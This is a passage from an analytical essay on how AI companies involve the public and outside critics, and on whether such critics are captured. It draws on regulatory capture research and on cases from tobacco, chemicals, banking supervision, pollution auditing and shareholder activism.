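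Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains at length how Claude should behave. Outside experts from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and 64% said they feared it would cause job losses. The survey had about 50 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, but they answered questions about AI in general, whereas the earlier participants proposed rules and voted on them.

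### How much power did participants have?

The number of people consulted is a poor measure of their power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, proposed a better one, ranking programmes on eight rungs by how much control they gave citizens over the outcome.

| Rung | What participants can do | Closest example among these cases |
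|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Sit on powerless committees that officials use for publicity | None clearly |
| 2. Therapy | Take part in activities meant to correct their own attitudes | None |
| 3. Informing | Receive information, with no way to respond | Watching a summit's main speeches |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans |
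| 5. Placation | Give advice, while officials decide whether it is legitimate or feasible | OpenAI's work on the Model Spec and Anthropic's public constitution |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | The Sora talks, in part |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes or a veto on a particular programme | None |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | None |

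Anthropic's experiment is the hardest to place. The public's votes largely determined the test model's principles, which gave the public more power than placation normally does. But Anthropic alone decided what to do with Claude, and it adopted one principle. The Sora talks also do not fit their rung exactly, because the union negotiated with OpenAI but is not known to have gained a permanent share in the company's decisions.

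Arnstein's evidence came largely from Model Cities, a federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents angrily demanded it. She thought partnership worked best when citizens had an organised base to which their leaders were accountable, and enough money to pay those leaders and hire their own experts. SAG-AFTRA has all of these, but the 1,002 people who helped write Anthropic's public constitution, most of whom had probably never met, had none of them.

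Arnstein's ladder has limits when applied to AI. Residents of a neighbourhood have an obvious claim to control a programme meant for them, but it is less clear who should control a chatbot with users all over the world. Giving 1,000 Americans a veto over Claude would move only them up the ladder. Arnstein called it a simplification and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a single group.

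### Why companies rarely share decisions

Staff at AI companies have described some obstacles to giving the public more power. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI laboratories, and three were outside experts on public participation.

The interviewees generally thought involving the public was good, but few could describe a project they had worked on themselves. The method they mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, usually experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect.

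Long-term work with the public was expensive, many technical staff had no training in it, and it was often unclear who was responsible for it. Interviewees also found it hard to ask the public about a general-purpose model, because nobody could tell people exactly how others would use it. People could give clearer feedback on a specific product.

Some companies also seemed to want a particular answer. One employee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a company could use a conversation with a few Black people as proof that it was being fair. Two interviewees mentioned "participation washing", or using public involvement to look responsible without giving participants real influence.

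The study is small, and its interviewees were not typical. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of the people who agreed to talk were already interested in the subject. They should have known about any projects their companies were running, which probably makes the shortage of examples more significant. But employees with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, so the study is not evidence of how often companies push for a different answer.

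Groves and colleagues finished their interviews before OpenAI and Anthropic began their programmes. They found that companies had little incentive to publish what they learned from the public, and that some staff worried about giving away commercial secrets. But OpenAI released its participants' responses in 2025, and Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the votes and the code they used to process them. Outsiders can therefore check which of the public's proposals Anthropic left out of its test model, although they still can't reverse the decision.

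## How does working with a company change its critics, and what prevents it?

Evaluators, advisers and campaign partners may work with a developer for years, long enough for the relationship to change them, whereas the people who voted on Anthropic's rules or ranked answers for OpenAI were involved only briefly. Most of what researchers know about how long relationships like these change people comes from studies of government regulators, who also spend years working with the companies they are supposed to restrain.

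### Favours, information and culture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of regulatory capture. Stigler thought industries acquire regulation much as they acquire other things, by trading for it. Politicians can offer subsidies or keep out competitors, and the industry can offer votes, campaign money and jobs. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade keep newcomers out. Stigler concluded that an industry generally obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* when warning that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them.

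The industry tends to out-lobby the public because some interests have much more at stake than others, and some find it much harder to organise (Engstrom 2013 summarises the argument). If a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and earns five companies $20 million each, each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but hardly anyone else has reason to write a letter.

A critic can offer a developer approval or silence, though not favorable laws. In return, the developer can offer jobs, grants, computing power or continued access. If Stigler's account also holds for critics, they will soften their criticism when the developer's offer is worth more to them than the support they would lose. Critics with few other sources of money or data should then change the most, while those who accept nothing from the developer should hardly change.

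A second theory is that regulators often need facts that only the industry has, so even an honest official may see the industry's problems largely as the industry describes them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one version, "information capture", in which companies submit so much complex material that an agency struggles to evaluate it. A critic who depends on a developer for information could likewise reach conclusions that favour the developer without taking any money. The critic might also avoid confronting the company for fear that it would share less next time.

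Evidence from American consultations on AI gives only limited support to Wagner's version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The results suggest that companies are not overwhelming regulators through public comments alone. But the study counted citations, and a developer's main advantage is probably unpublished information that nobody else can cite.

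Tran and colleagues also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A developer's detailed reply to a critic is likewise not proof of the critic's influence.

The third theory is cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the opinions of people they identify with, know, or consider high-status. This can happen even when regulators take no bribes and have the facts they need.

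Kwak draws on experiments in which group membership or status influenced people for no obvious rational reason. Swiss officers in training, whom the army had randomly assigned to platoons, trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers. In another experiment, players in a bargaining game offered more money to participants whom the researchers had called "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Relationships also matter when no money changes hands. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues could watch them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

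Steve Randy Waldman, a financial blogger, described something similar after the US Treasury invited him and other bloggers to a meeting in November 2009. He wrote that he was flattered and left with more sympathy for the officials, and had therefore been "corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar meeting the following March and reports that the only material benefit to the guests was cookies. Waldman's reaction is hard to explain with Stigler's theory.

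If Kwak is right, refusing payment will not fully protect an AI critic from a developer's influence. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices should be the most susceptible, because they see its staff every day and often have similar educations and interests. The influence should also be stronger when the evidence is unclear, as it is in much forecasting about advanced AI, because people then rely more on those they trust.

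Identity can also protect a regulator from industry influence. Kwak contrasts financial regulators, few of whom took the job to protect consumers, with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably joined to protect the environment. A critic who joins a developer's panel with strong convictions and stays close to other critics may likewise resist the company's view of itself.

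### When is a critic captured?

A critic who works with a developer may become friendlier for good reasons, such as learning that its safety work is better than it looked from outside. A change of tone is therefore not enough evidence that the critic has been co-opted.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for accusations against regulators. The accuser should:

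1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss also define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly, so one bad decision would not normally be enough to show it. A motive is not enough either. They compare weak accusations to a murder case in which the only evidence against a son is that he argued with his father a few days earlier, which is a reason to investigate him but not to convict him.

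In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that it satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have often used the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records a prediction. The letter shows that Olney saw the value of a weak overseer as a source of legitimacy, but proving capture would require evidence that the commission behaved as he expected.

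Their standard needs some adjustment for critics, who have no duty to carry out a law. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested that one way to identify the public interest is to look at statutes. For a critic, the closest equivalent is a public record of what they wanted before the relationship began. An accuser should then show that the critic repeatedly moved away from those aims and that the developer deliberately helped cause this. It would also help to show that the critic wasn't responding to new evidence.

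The evidence that Common Sense Media was captured is weak, although one of its decisions comes close to meeting the standard. The group set out what it wanted in its first ballot measure, then gave up a new right for families to sue when it negotiated with OpenAI. But it also won concessions, so the episode looks more like a compromise. The shift did not persist in the group's other work either, as it later criticised OpenAI's product for teenagers.

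The case that METR is biased is also incomplete. METR has social ties to AI companies and uses free tokens, which are reasons to look for bias, and it disclosed that good relationships had affected one report. But it later published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic tried to soften METR's judgment.

Such a strict standard can miss cases like Nathan Labenz's. By his own account, he kept quiet about a fault in GPT-4 partly because he worried about his company's relationship with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the relationship to keep him quiet about the fault, so the accusation would fail on intent, even though the public went without the warning.

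It therefore makes sense to require strong evidence before accusing a developer or a critic, but much less before adding safeguards. Kwak makes a similar argument about cultural capture. He concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it was decisive, because regulators nearly always have other plausible reasons for what they believe. He still thinks guarding only against bribery would be a mistake.

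Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse than having none, from weak capture, which reduces its benefits without eliminating them. They object to recommending deregulation as soon as some capture is found. Dickinson, by contrast, treats the risk of capture as one reason to avoid most technology-specific laws and rely on general law instead.

A somewhat biased evaluator may be better than none. This is less likely if the public takes the evaluator's presence as proof of safety, because people may then stop campaigning for stronger oversight.

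### How do AI companies influence policy?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly in the United States and included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked at a company developing general-purpose AI models. The researchers asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed the experts a list of ways companies could influence policy and asked which mattered most.

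| Channel | Example | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research that suits the company | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
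| Media capture | Sponsoring articles or hosting events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting sympathetic candidates | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of a standards body | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Critics who work with developers risk letting the developers set their agenda. A developer that invites an outsider to test whether its model will help make a weapon has chosen the question. The outsider may answer it honestly but have no time left to study the model's effects on jobs or surveillance. One interviewee warned that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else.

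Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak says financial regulators identified with banks. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the experts agreed much less on the other goals, which makes it hard to state the public interest as Carpenter and Moss require.

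The counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, so they are poor evidence of how well each channel works. The list may also have prompted people to mention channels they would otherwise have forgotten. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they left out both company staff and ways industry influence might benefit the public. The interviews are nearly three years old.

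In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger catalogue, Birhane, Angius and colleagues are less cautious about how far capture has gone. They searched news articles from around major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good for finding attempts at influence, but they seldom show what officials would have done without that influence.

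Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a company can support academics who already agree with it, for example by putting them on advisory boards, instead of changing anyone's mind. The artists who protested about Sora suspected OpenAI of choosing them in this way.

A group of critics can become much milder over time if a developer renews access less often for the harsh ones. Suppose a developer gives access to 50 harsh critics and 50 mild ones, and each year renews 60% of the harsh and 90% of the mild. After three years, about 11 harsh critics and 36 mild ones remain. The share of harsh critics has fallen from 50% to 23% although nobody's opinion has changed, so checking individual critics for signs of capture would not reveal the shift.

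One academic told the researchers about standing in a small circle of people at a conference on AI fairness, all very critical of corporate influence. When asked whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large share said they had. Critics and companies can be this close, but past affiliation had evidently not stopped these people from criticising corporate influence.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

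Critics can help a company resist regulation even if they don't soften their criticism. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use safety evaluations in two ways that reinforce each other. Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They also describe the science of evaluation as young, and use this as a reason to fund more research and postpone binding rules. That research then makes the voluntary system look more credible.

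Their examples include Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature.

Outside evaluators and government institutes add to the credibility of this system. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the rating agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to be generous. The comparison fits paid assessors better than it fits METR, which takes no fees from developers.

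Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques are ineffective, and the science really is immature. METR's Ajeya Cotra has said that there are no settled methods for some of the most important tests. An evaluator who admits this gives a developer an argument against detailed regulation, but also gives everyone else a reason not to rely on the developer's voluntary tests. The uncertainty supports both conclusions equally well, so a developer that uses only the first is being selective. Evaluators can make this selective use harder by saying what they think the uncertainty implies for the law.

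### Examiners who work inside banks

Amodei compared embedded AI evaluators to bank supervisors. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they have still had trouble staying independent. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff from a new consumer protection agency. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator he worked for.

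After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had missed the danger. His confidential 2009 report, based on interviews with New York Fed staff, described a culture in which people sought consensus, feared speaking up and deferred too much to the banks. He recommended hiring examiners who would challenge others and encouraging them to do so.

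Carmen Segarra, one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the report, joined in late 2011. While working as an examiner at Goldman Sachs, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014. In one, examiners had just questioned Goldman about a deal that a senior colleague considered legal but "shady", and a colleague worried that too much criticism might discourage the bank from volunteering such information. A critic who depends on a company for information might be expected to behave the same way.

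Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. The Fed denied that the two were connected and said it dismissed her because of her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

The recordings covered a few months at one bank, and journalists chose which parts to publish. Beim's interviews covered more of the institution but could not show whether deference made supervision more lenient. Neither investigation compared resident examiners with similar examiners who worked elsewhere.

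*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, is the best-known statistical study of leniency. It compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same American banks. A rule makes the supervisors take turns examining these banks, and the timing does not depend on a bank's condition, so differences in the ratings probably come from the supervisors. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The more lenient states tended to have more bank failures.

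State officials seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because their resources differed. They are closer to local banks, but the study did not find that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs there. The study is evidence that who supervises a bank affects the result, even under identical rules, but it did not directly test the effect of supervisors working inside a bank.

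These studies suggest different safeguards for AI evaluators. Rotating them would limit the growth of personal ties, though each newcomer would need time to understand the company. A 2004 American law bars a bank's senior examiners from taking paid work at that bank for a year after they leave government. A similar delay for evaluators would reduce the influence of a possible future job, but the Agarwal study suggests that other causes of leniency would remain.

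### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could therefore lose a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The experiment lasted two years and changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

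1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, so factories could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so factories could not withhold payment.
3. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

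Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

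Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, roughly a fifth of the typical variation among factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, as they had the most reason to fear that the regulator would act on an accurate report.

The changes work together because they remove different incentives to misreport. Suppose next year's contract is worth 100 to an auditor, and honestly reporting a violation carries a 60% chance of losing it. Honesty then has an expected cost of 60. Random assignment and central payment remove that cost, but the auditor could still save 20 by skipping the visit and inventing a reading. If technicians check one report in five and being caught costs the auditor 150, inventing a reading has an expected cost of 30, which is more than the 20 saved.

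The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of each one. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment in its rules in 2015.

The experiment would be harder to repeat in AI because two evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, while two technicians measuring the same chimney can expect similar results. Few organisations are also qualified to do the work, and some specialise in only one kind of risk. Random assignment might begin with tests that several groups can already run, such as tests of whether a model's safeguards stop it from giving dangerous instructions.

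The reduction in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the factories. If nobody can require a developer to act on an evaluator's findings, better incentives may produce more accurate reports without making the models any safer.

### Giving critics a seat and the power to sue

Legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called tripartism, which gives critics more power, in a 1991 article and their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted regulators and companies to cooperate, because cooperation is often cheaper and more effective than fighting over every violation. But they recognised that a regulator who wants to avoid conflict may become too cooperative.

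Their solution was to add a public interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information available to the regulator, have a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company.

Each right makes the others more useful. A group with a seat but no information has to accept what the other parties tell it. A group with both can object to a bad deal, but the company can ignore the objection unless the group can sue. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that groups would seldom need to, because the threat of a lawsuit would encourage regulators to enforce the law themselves.

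A company might capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's position contestable, so that a rival could replace it if it became too friendly with the company. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of winning over any one group. If five groups can each expose a bad deal and the company has to win them over separately, its chance of silencing all five is about 17%. The chance would be higher if the groups depended on the same donor or shared the same opinions.

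California's dispute over children's chatbots is a rough example of such rivalry. After Common Sense reached its deal with OpenAI, other groups, including Fairplay and Encode AI, attacked the deal's weaknesses, and it never became law. OpenAI could not settle the issue by satisfying one respected critic. But the other groups had no right to attend the private negotiations, so they could object only after the two sides had agreed on a text.

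Tripartism could let a group that refuses every compromise block an agreement that would help the public, and rivalry between groups might reward the one that sounds toughest. Companies may also share less information if they expect their opponents to see it. Ayres and Braithwaite supported their proposal mainly with theory and examples, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Parts of the idea already exist in law. The American Clean Water Act, for instance, lets citizens sue polluters.

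### Which of these safeguards do AI developers use?

| Safeguard | Current practice in AI |
|---|---|
| The company does not choose its evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators |
| Independent funding | METR takes donations and refuses fees, but uses free tokens; OpenAI offers to pay its assessors |
| A second evaluator checks the findings | OpenAI has four assessors, each with its own agreed scope; Anthropic's redactions make METR's work hard to check |
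| Limits on conflicts of interest | METR disclosed a job offer to one of its staff and had a colleague review that person's work |
| Critics see the evidence | METR saw unpublished data, but Anthropic refused to give it to a British parliamentary committee |
| Critics have a seat | Paul Christiano serves on the OpenAI committee that can hold back a release |
| Critics can sue | California lets families sue over children's chatbots in some circumstances; METR cannot force a developer to act |

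Developers have gone furthest in sharing information with selected outsiders. They have done the least to stop choosing their own evaluators, which was the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed. Independent funding is more common than independent selection, but it solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator that takes no money from the company may still need its permission to do another evaluation.

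Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Many of their interviewees were pessimistic about specific remedies for cultural capture, but the researchers suggest recruiting people from varied backgrounds and making them aware of the risk. More expertise outside the companies would also make the Gujarat approach more practical, because random assignment needs several qualified evaluators.

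Developers could adopt some of these safeguards without waiting for a law. They could pay into a shared fund and let an independent body assign evaluators, as the central fund did in Gujarat. They could also let a second group repeat part of each evaluation under the same confidentiality rules. A developer that shares Anthropic's concern about revealing secrets to competitors could still use a second group if it chose that group carefully.

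## Did companies in other industries change when they let critics in?

Tobacco, chemical and clothing companies faced hostile critics long before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to study the effects of letting critics in. In some studies, companies became more willing to listen. In others, they gained a better reputation, but there is little sign that their conduct improved as a result.

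### Philip Morris and its moderate opponents

In 1995 the American cigarette maker Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, a long-term plan to ensure that smoking and the company stayed socially acceptable. Outsiders know about it because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. One part of the plan, called "Fair Play", was meant to weaken the tobacco control movement, whose strengths the company listed as funding, credibility and unity.

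Joshua Slavitt, who directed work on policy issues at Philip Morris, recommended building relationships with "moderate" groups. He thought the most promising subject was legislation to stop children buying cigarettes. If a group accepted the company's offer, Philip Morris could advertise their cooperation, and if the group refused, the company could question its "true agenda". Slavitt also expected the relationships to make the remaining groups look like prohibitionists and to cause disputes within the movement.

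In 1998 Philip Morris offered to help fund and design an anti-smoking programme for 4-H, an American youth organisation. The national office accepted, but many state and local clubs refused under pressure from tobacco control groups. The company's staff concluded that next time they should approach local groups first, because critics would find that harder to "detect and sabotage".

The share of Americans with a favourable impression of Philip Morris rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% in 2000, according to the company's own polling. But Philip Morris was also giving to charity and presenting itself as a responsible company in other ways, so the polls can't show how much its relationships with critics contributed.

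The documents are direct evidence of intent. Carpenter and Moss require such evidence before accusing an industry of capture, and outsiders rarely have it. The documents are weaker evidence that the plan worked. For example, staff drafted newspaper articles attacking the movement's "extremists", but apparently none appeared. The last mention of Sunrise in the documents is from 2000, and by then executives knew that the public might read what they wrote.

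In 2003 Philip Morris reportedly negotiated with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of its main opponents, over a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The company publicly called this a "partnership", which dismayed the campaign. The bill failed, but Congress passed a similar law in 2009, again with the company's support. This episode is harder to judge because the campaigners may have got a law they badly wanted with help from a company that was using them to improve its image.

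Much of the public health world decided not to work with tobacco companies. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty directs governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, and *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* says this has made it increasingly hard for tobacco companies to influence policy directly. In early 2019, a foundation funded by Philip Morris International asked the WHO to consider working with it. *Public health round-up* reported that the WHO's director-general refused and urged governments to do the same. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* says the foundation announced the end of its funding agreement with the company in 2023 and changed its name the next year.

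### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the programme as an attempt to change corporate culture, and report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

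Responsible Care gave critics a place in the programme. Its first principle was to recognise and respond to community concerns, and many plants set up community advisory panels, where local residents regularly met managers. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study, lists involving the community in decisions among the programme's aims, along with reducing accidents and building the industry's credibility.

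The American programme had few requirements that an outsider could check. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. In principle, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

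In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used figures for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, taken from the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires factories to file. They added up each facility's releases, weighting more dangerous chemicals more heavily, and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size and type. Then they measured how the gap changed from year to year.

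Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and neither of King and Lenox's analyses suggests that the programme made them improve faster. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because this method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak.

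The whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked as a "smoke screen", making good and bad members look alike and turning outside attention towards companies that hadn't joined. Lenox later told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) also includes the industry's reply.

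Any such comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company that struggles to reduce pollution might join to get help, and one that was going to reduce it anyway might join to get the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, but the rules should not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana falls anyway, the programme is a more likely explanation.

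The researchers found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used pollution per employee because they had no figures for output. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than equivalent non-members', enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that what a company learns about reducing pollution at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper at the next, which may not always be true.

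The programme may have done better on safety. In a separate study of accidents, the same two researchers found that members did improve. None of these studies compared plants with and without community panels, so a panel might have changed an emergency plan or the route of a tanker lorry without affecting the figures.

The association did eventually strengthen the programme. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and introduced outside verification for plant security. He also pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, certification by an independent third party became compulsory for all members in 2005, so the programme won international recognition before it had this requirement. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise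 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, two of its most effective critics were academics who used public data and did not sit on any panel.

Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year through a project with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* reports that the group then contacted 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted. Dow's results are a good argument for collaboration, but Dow was willing to try it and saved money by doing so.

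### How defensive measures open a company up

The best evidence that pressure from critics can change a company comes from Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*. They followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009 and counted the boycotts and shareholder proposals each firm faced. A shareholder proposal asks a company to change a policy, such as its treatment of animals, and goes to a vote at the annual meeting unless the two sides settle first or the company gets permission to exclude it.

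Only 22% of the 210 boycotts ended in a concession. But firms that faced more challenges were more likely to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject. McDonnell and colleagues think firms did this to protect their image, but that it had consequences the firms had not intended. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the priorities stated in its report and point out where it falls short. A committee makes particular directors responsible for social issues, so they have a reason to act before a problem becomes a scandal.

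Activists accused Nike of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s to the 1990s, and for most of that time the company replied that it did not own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1999 and carried out more than 600 factory audits over the next five years. It created a board committee and began publishing a report in 2001. Over two decades, it conceded all but two of the social proposals its shareholders submitted.

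To test the idea across many firms, McDonnell and colleagues scored each one on how it treated shareholder proposals. Agreeing to a proposal counted in the firm's favour, letting it go to a vote was neutral, and asking the regulator for permission to exclude it counted against the firm. If a firm agreed to *P* proposals and tried to exclude a smaller number, *N*, out of *V* in total, its score was (*P*² − *PN*)/*V*². A firm that agreed to three out of four and tried to exclude the other would score (9 − 3)/16, or about 0.38. Scores could range from −1, for a firm that tried to exclude every proposal, to 1, for a firm that agreed to them all.

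For each of 121 new reports or committees, the researchers then found a similar firm that had been about as likely to adopt one that year but had not. From before adoption to after it, the adopters' scores changed by 0.23 more than the matched firms' scores, about half the typical variation among firms. A gap remained four years later.

Much of that gap arose because firms without a new report or committee became less receptive, by about 0.15, while the adopters' scores rose by only about 0.09. The measures may have done more to stop companies from becoming less receptive, as others did, than to make hostile companies friendly.

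The study can't fully establish cause, because pairing firms removes only the differences that researchers can measure. For example, a new chief executive who wanted better relations with activists might both set up a committee and settle more proposals. The researchers did rule out some other explanations. Adopters were not noticeably more receptive beforehand than the firms they were paired with, and only three firms published their first report in the year after shareholders had asked for one.

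It is less certain whether the change benefited anyone outside the company. Firms that adopted these measures did not get better ratings for social responsibility, and the score records whether a company agreed to a proposal, not whether it did what it agreed to. McDonnell and colleagues leave open whether the measures led to real social improvements. They compare the process to the co-optation Selznick described, in which activists gradually influence the firm, but note that the activists might also become milder.

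A firm that opens up may also attract more critics. A follow-up paper, *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), argues that activists are most likely to target the most receptive firms and the most resistant ones. This helps activists, who can direct their effort where it is likely to work, but it gives companies a reason to stay only moderately receptive.

A company can change even after a challenge fails. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a 2011 proposal asking McDonald's to stop using foam cups. Shareholders voted it down, but it got enough support to attract the company's attention, and McDonald's began using paper cups in its American stores within two years.

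### Does a promise become a commitment?

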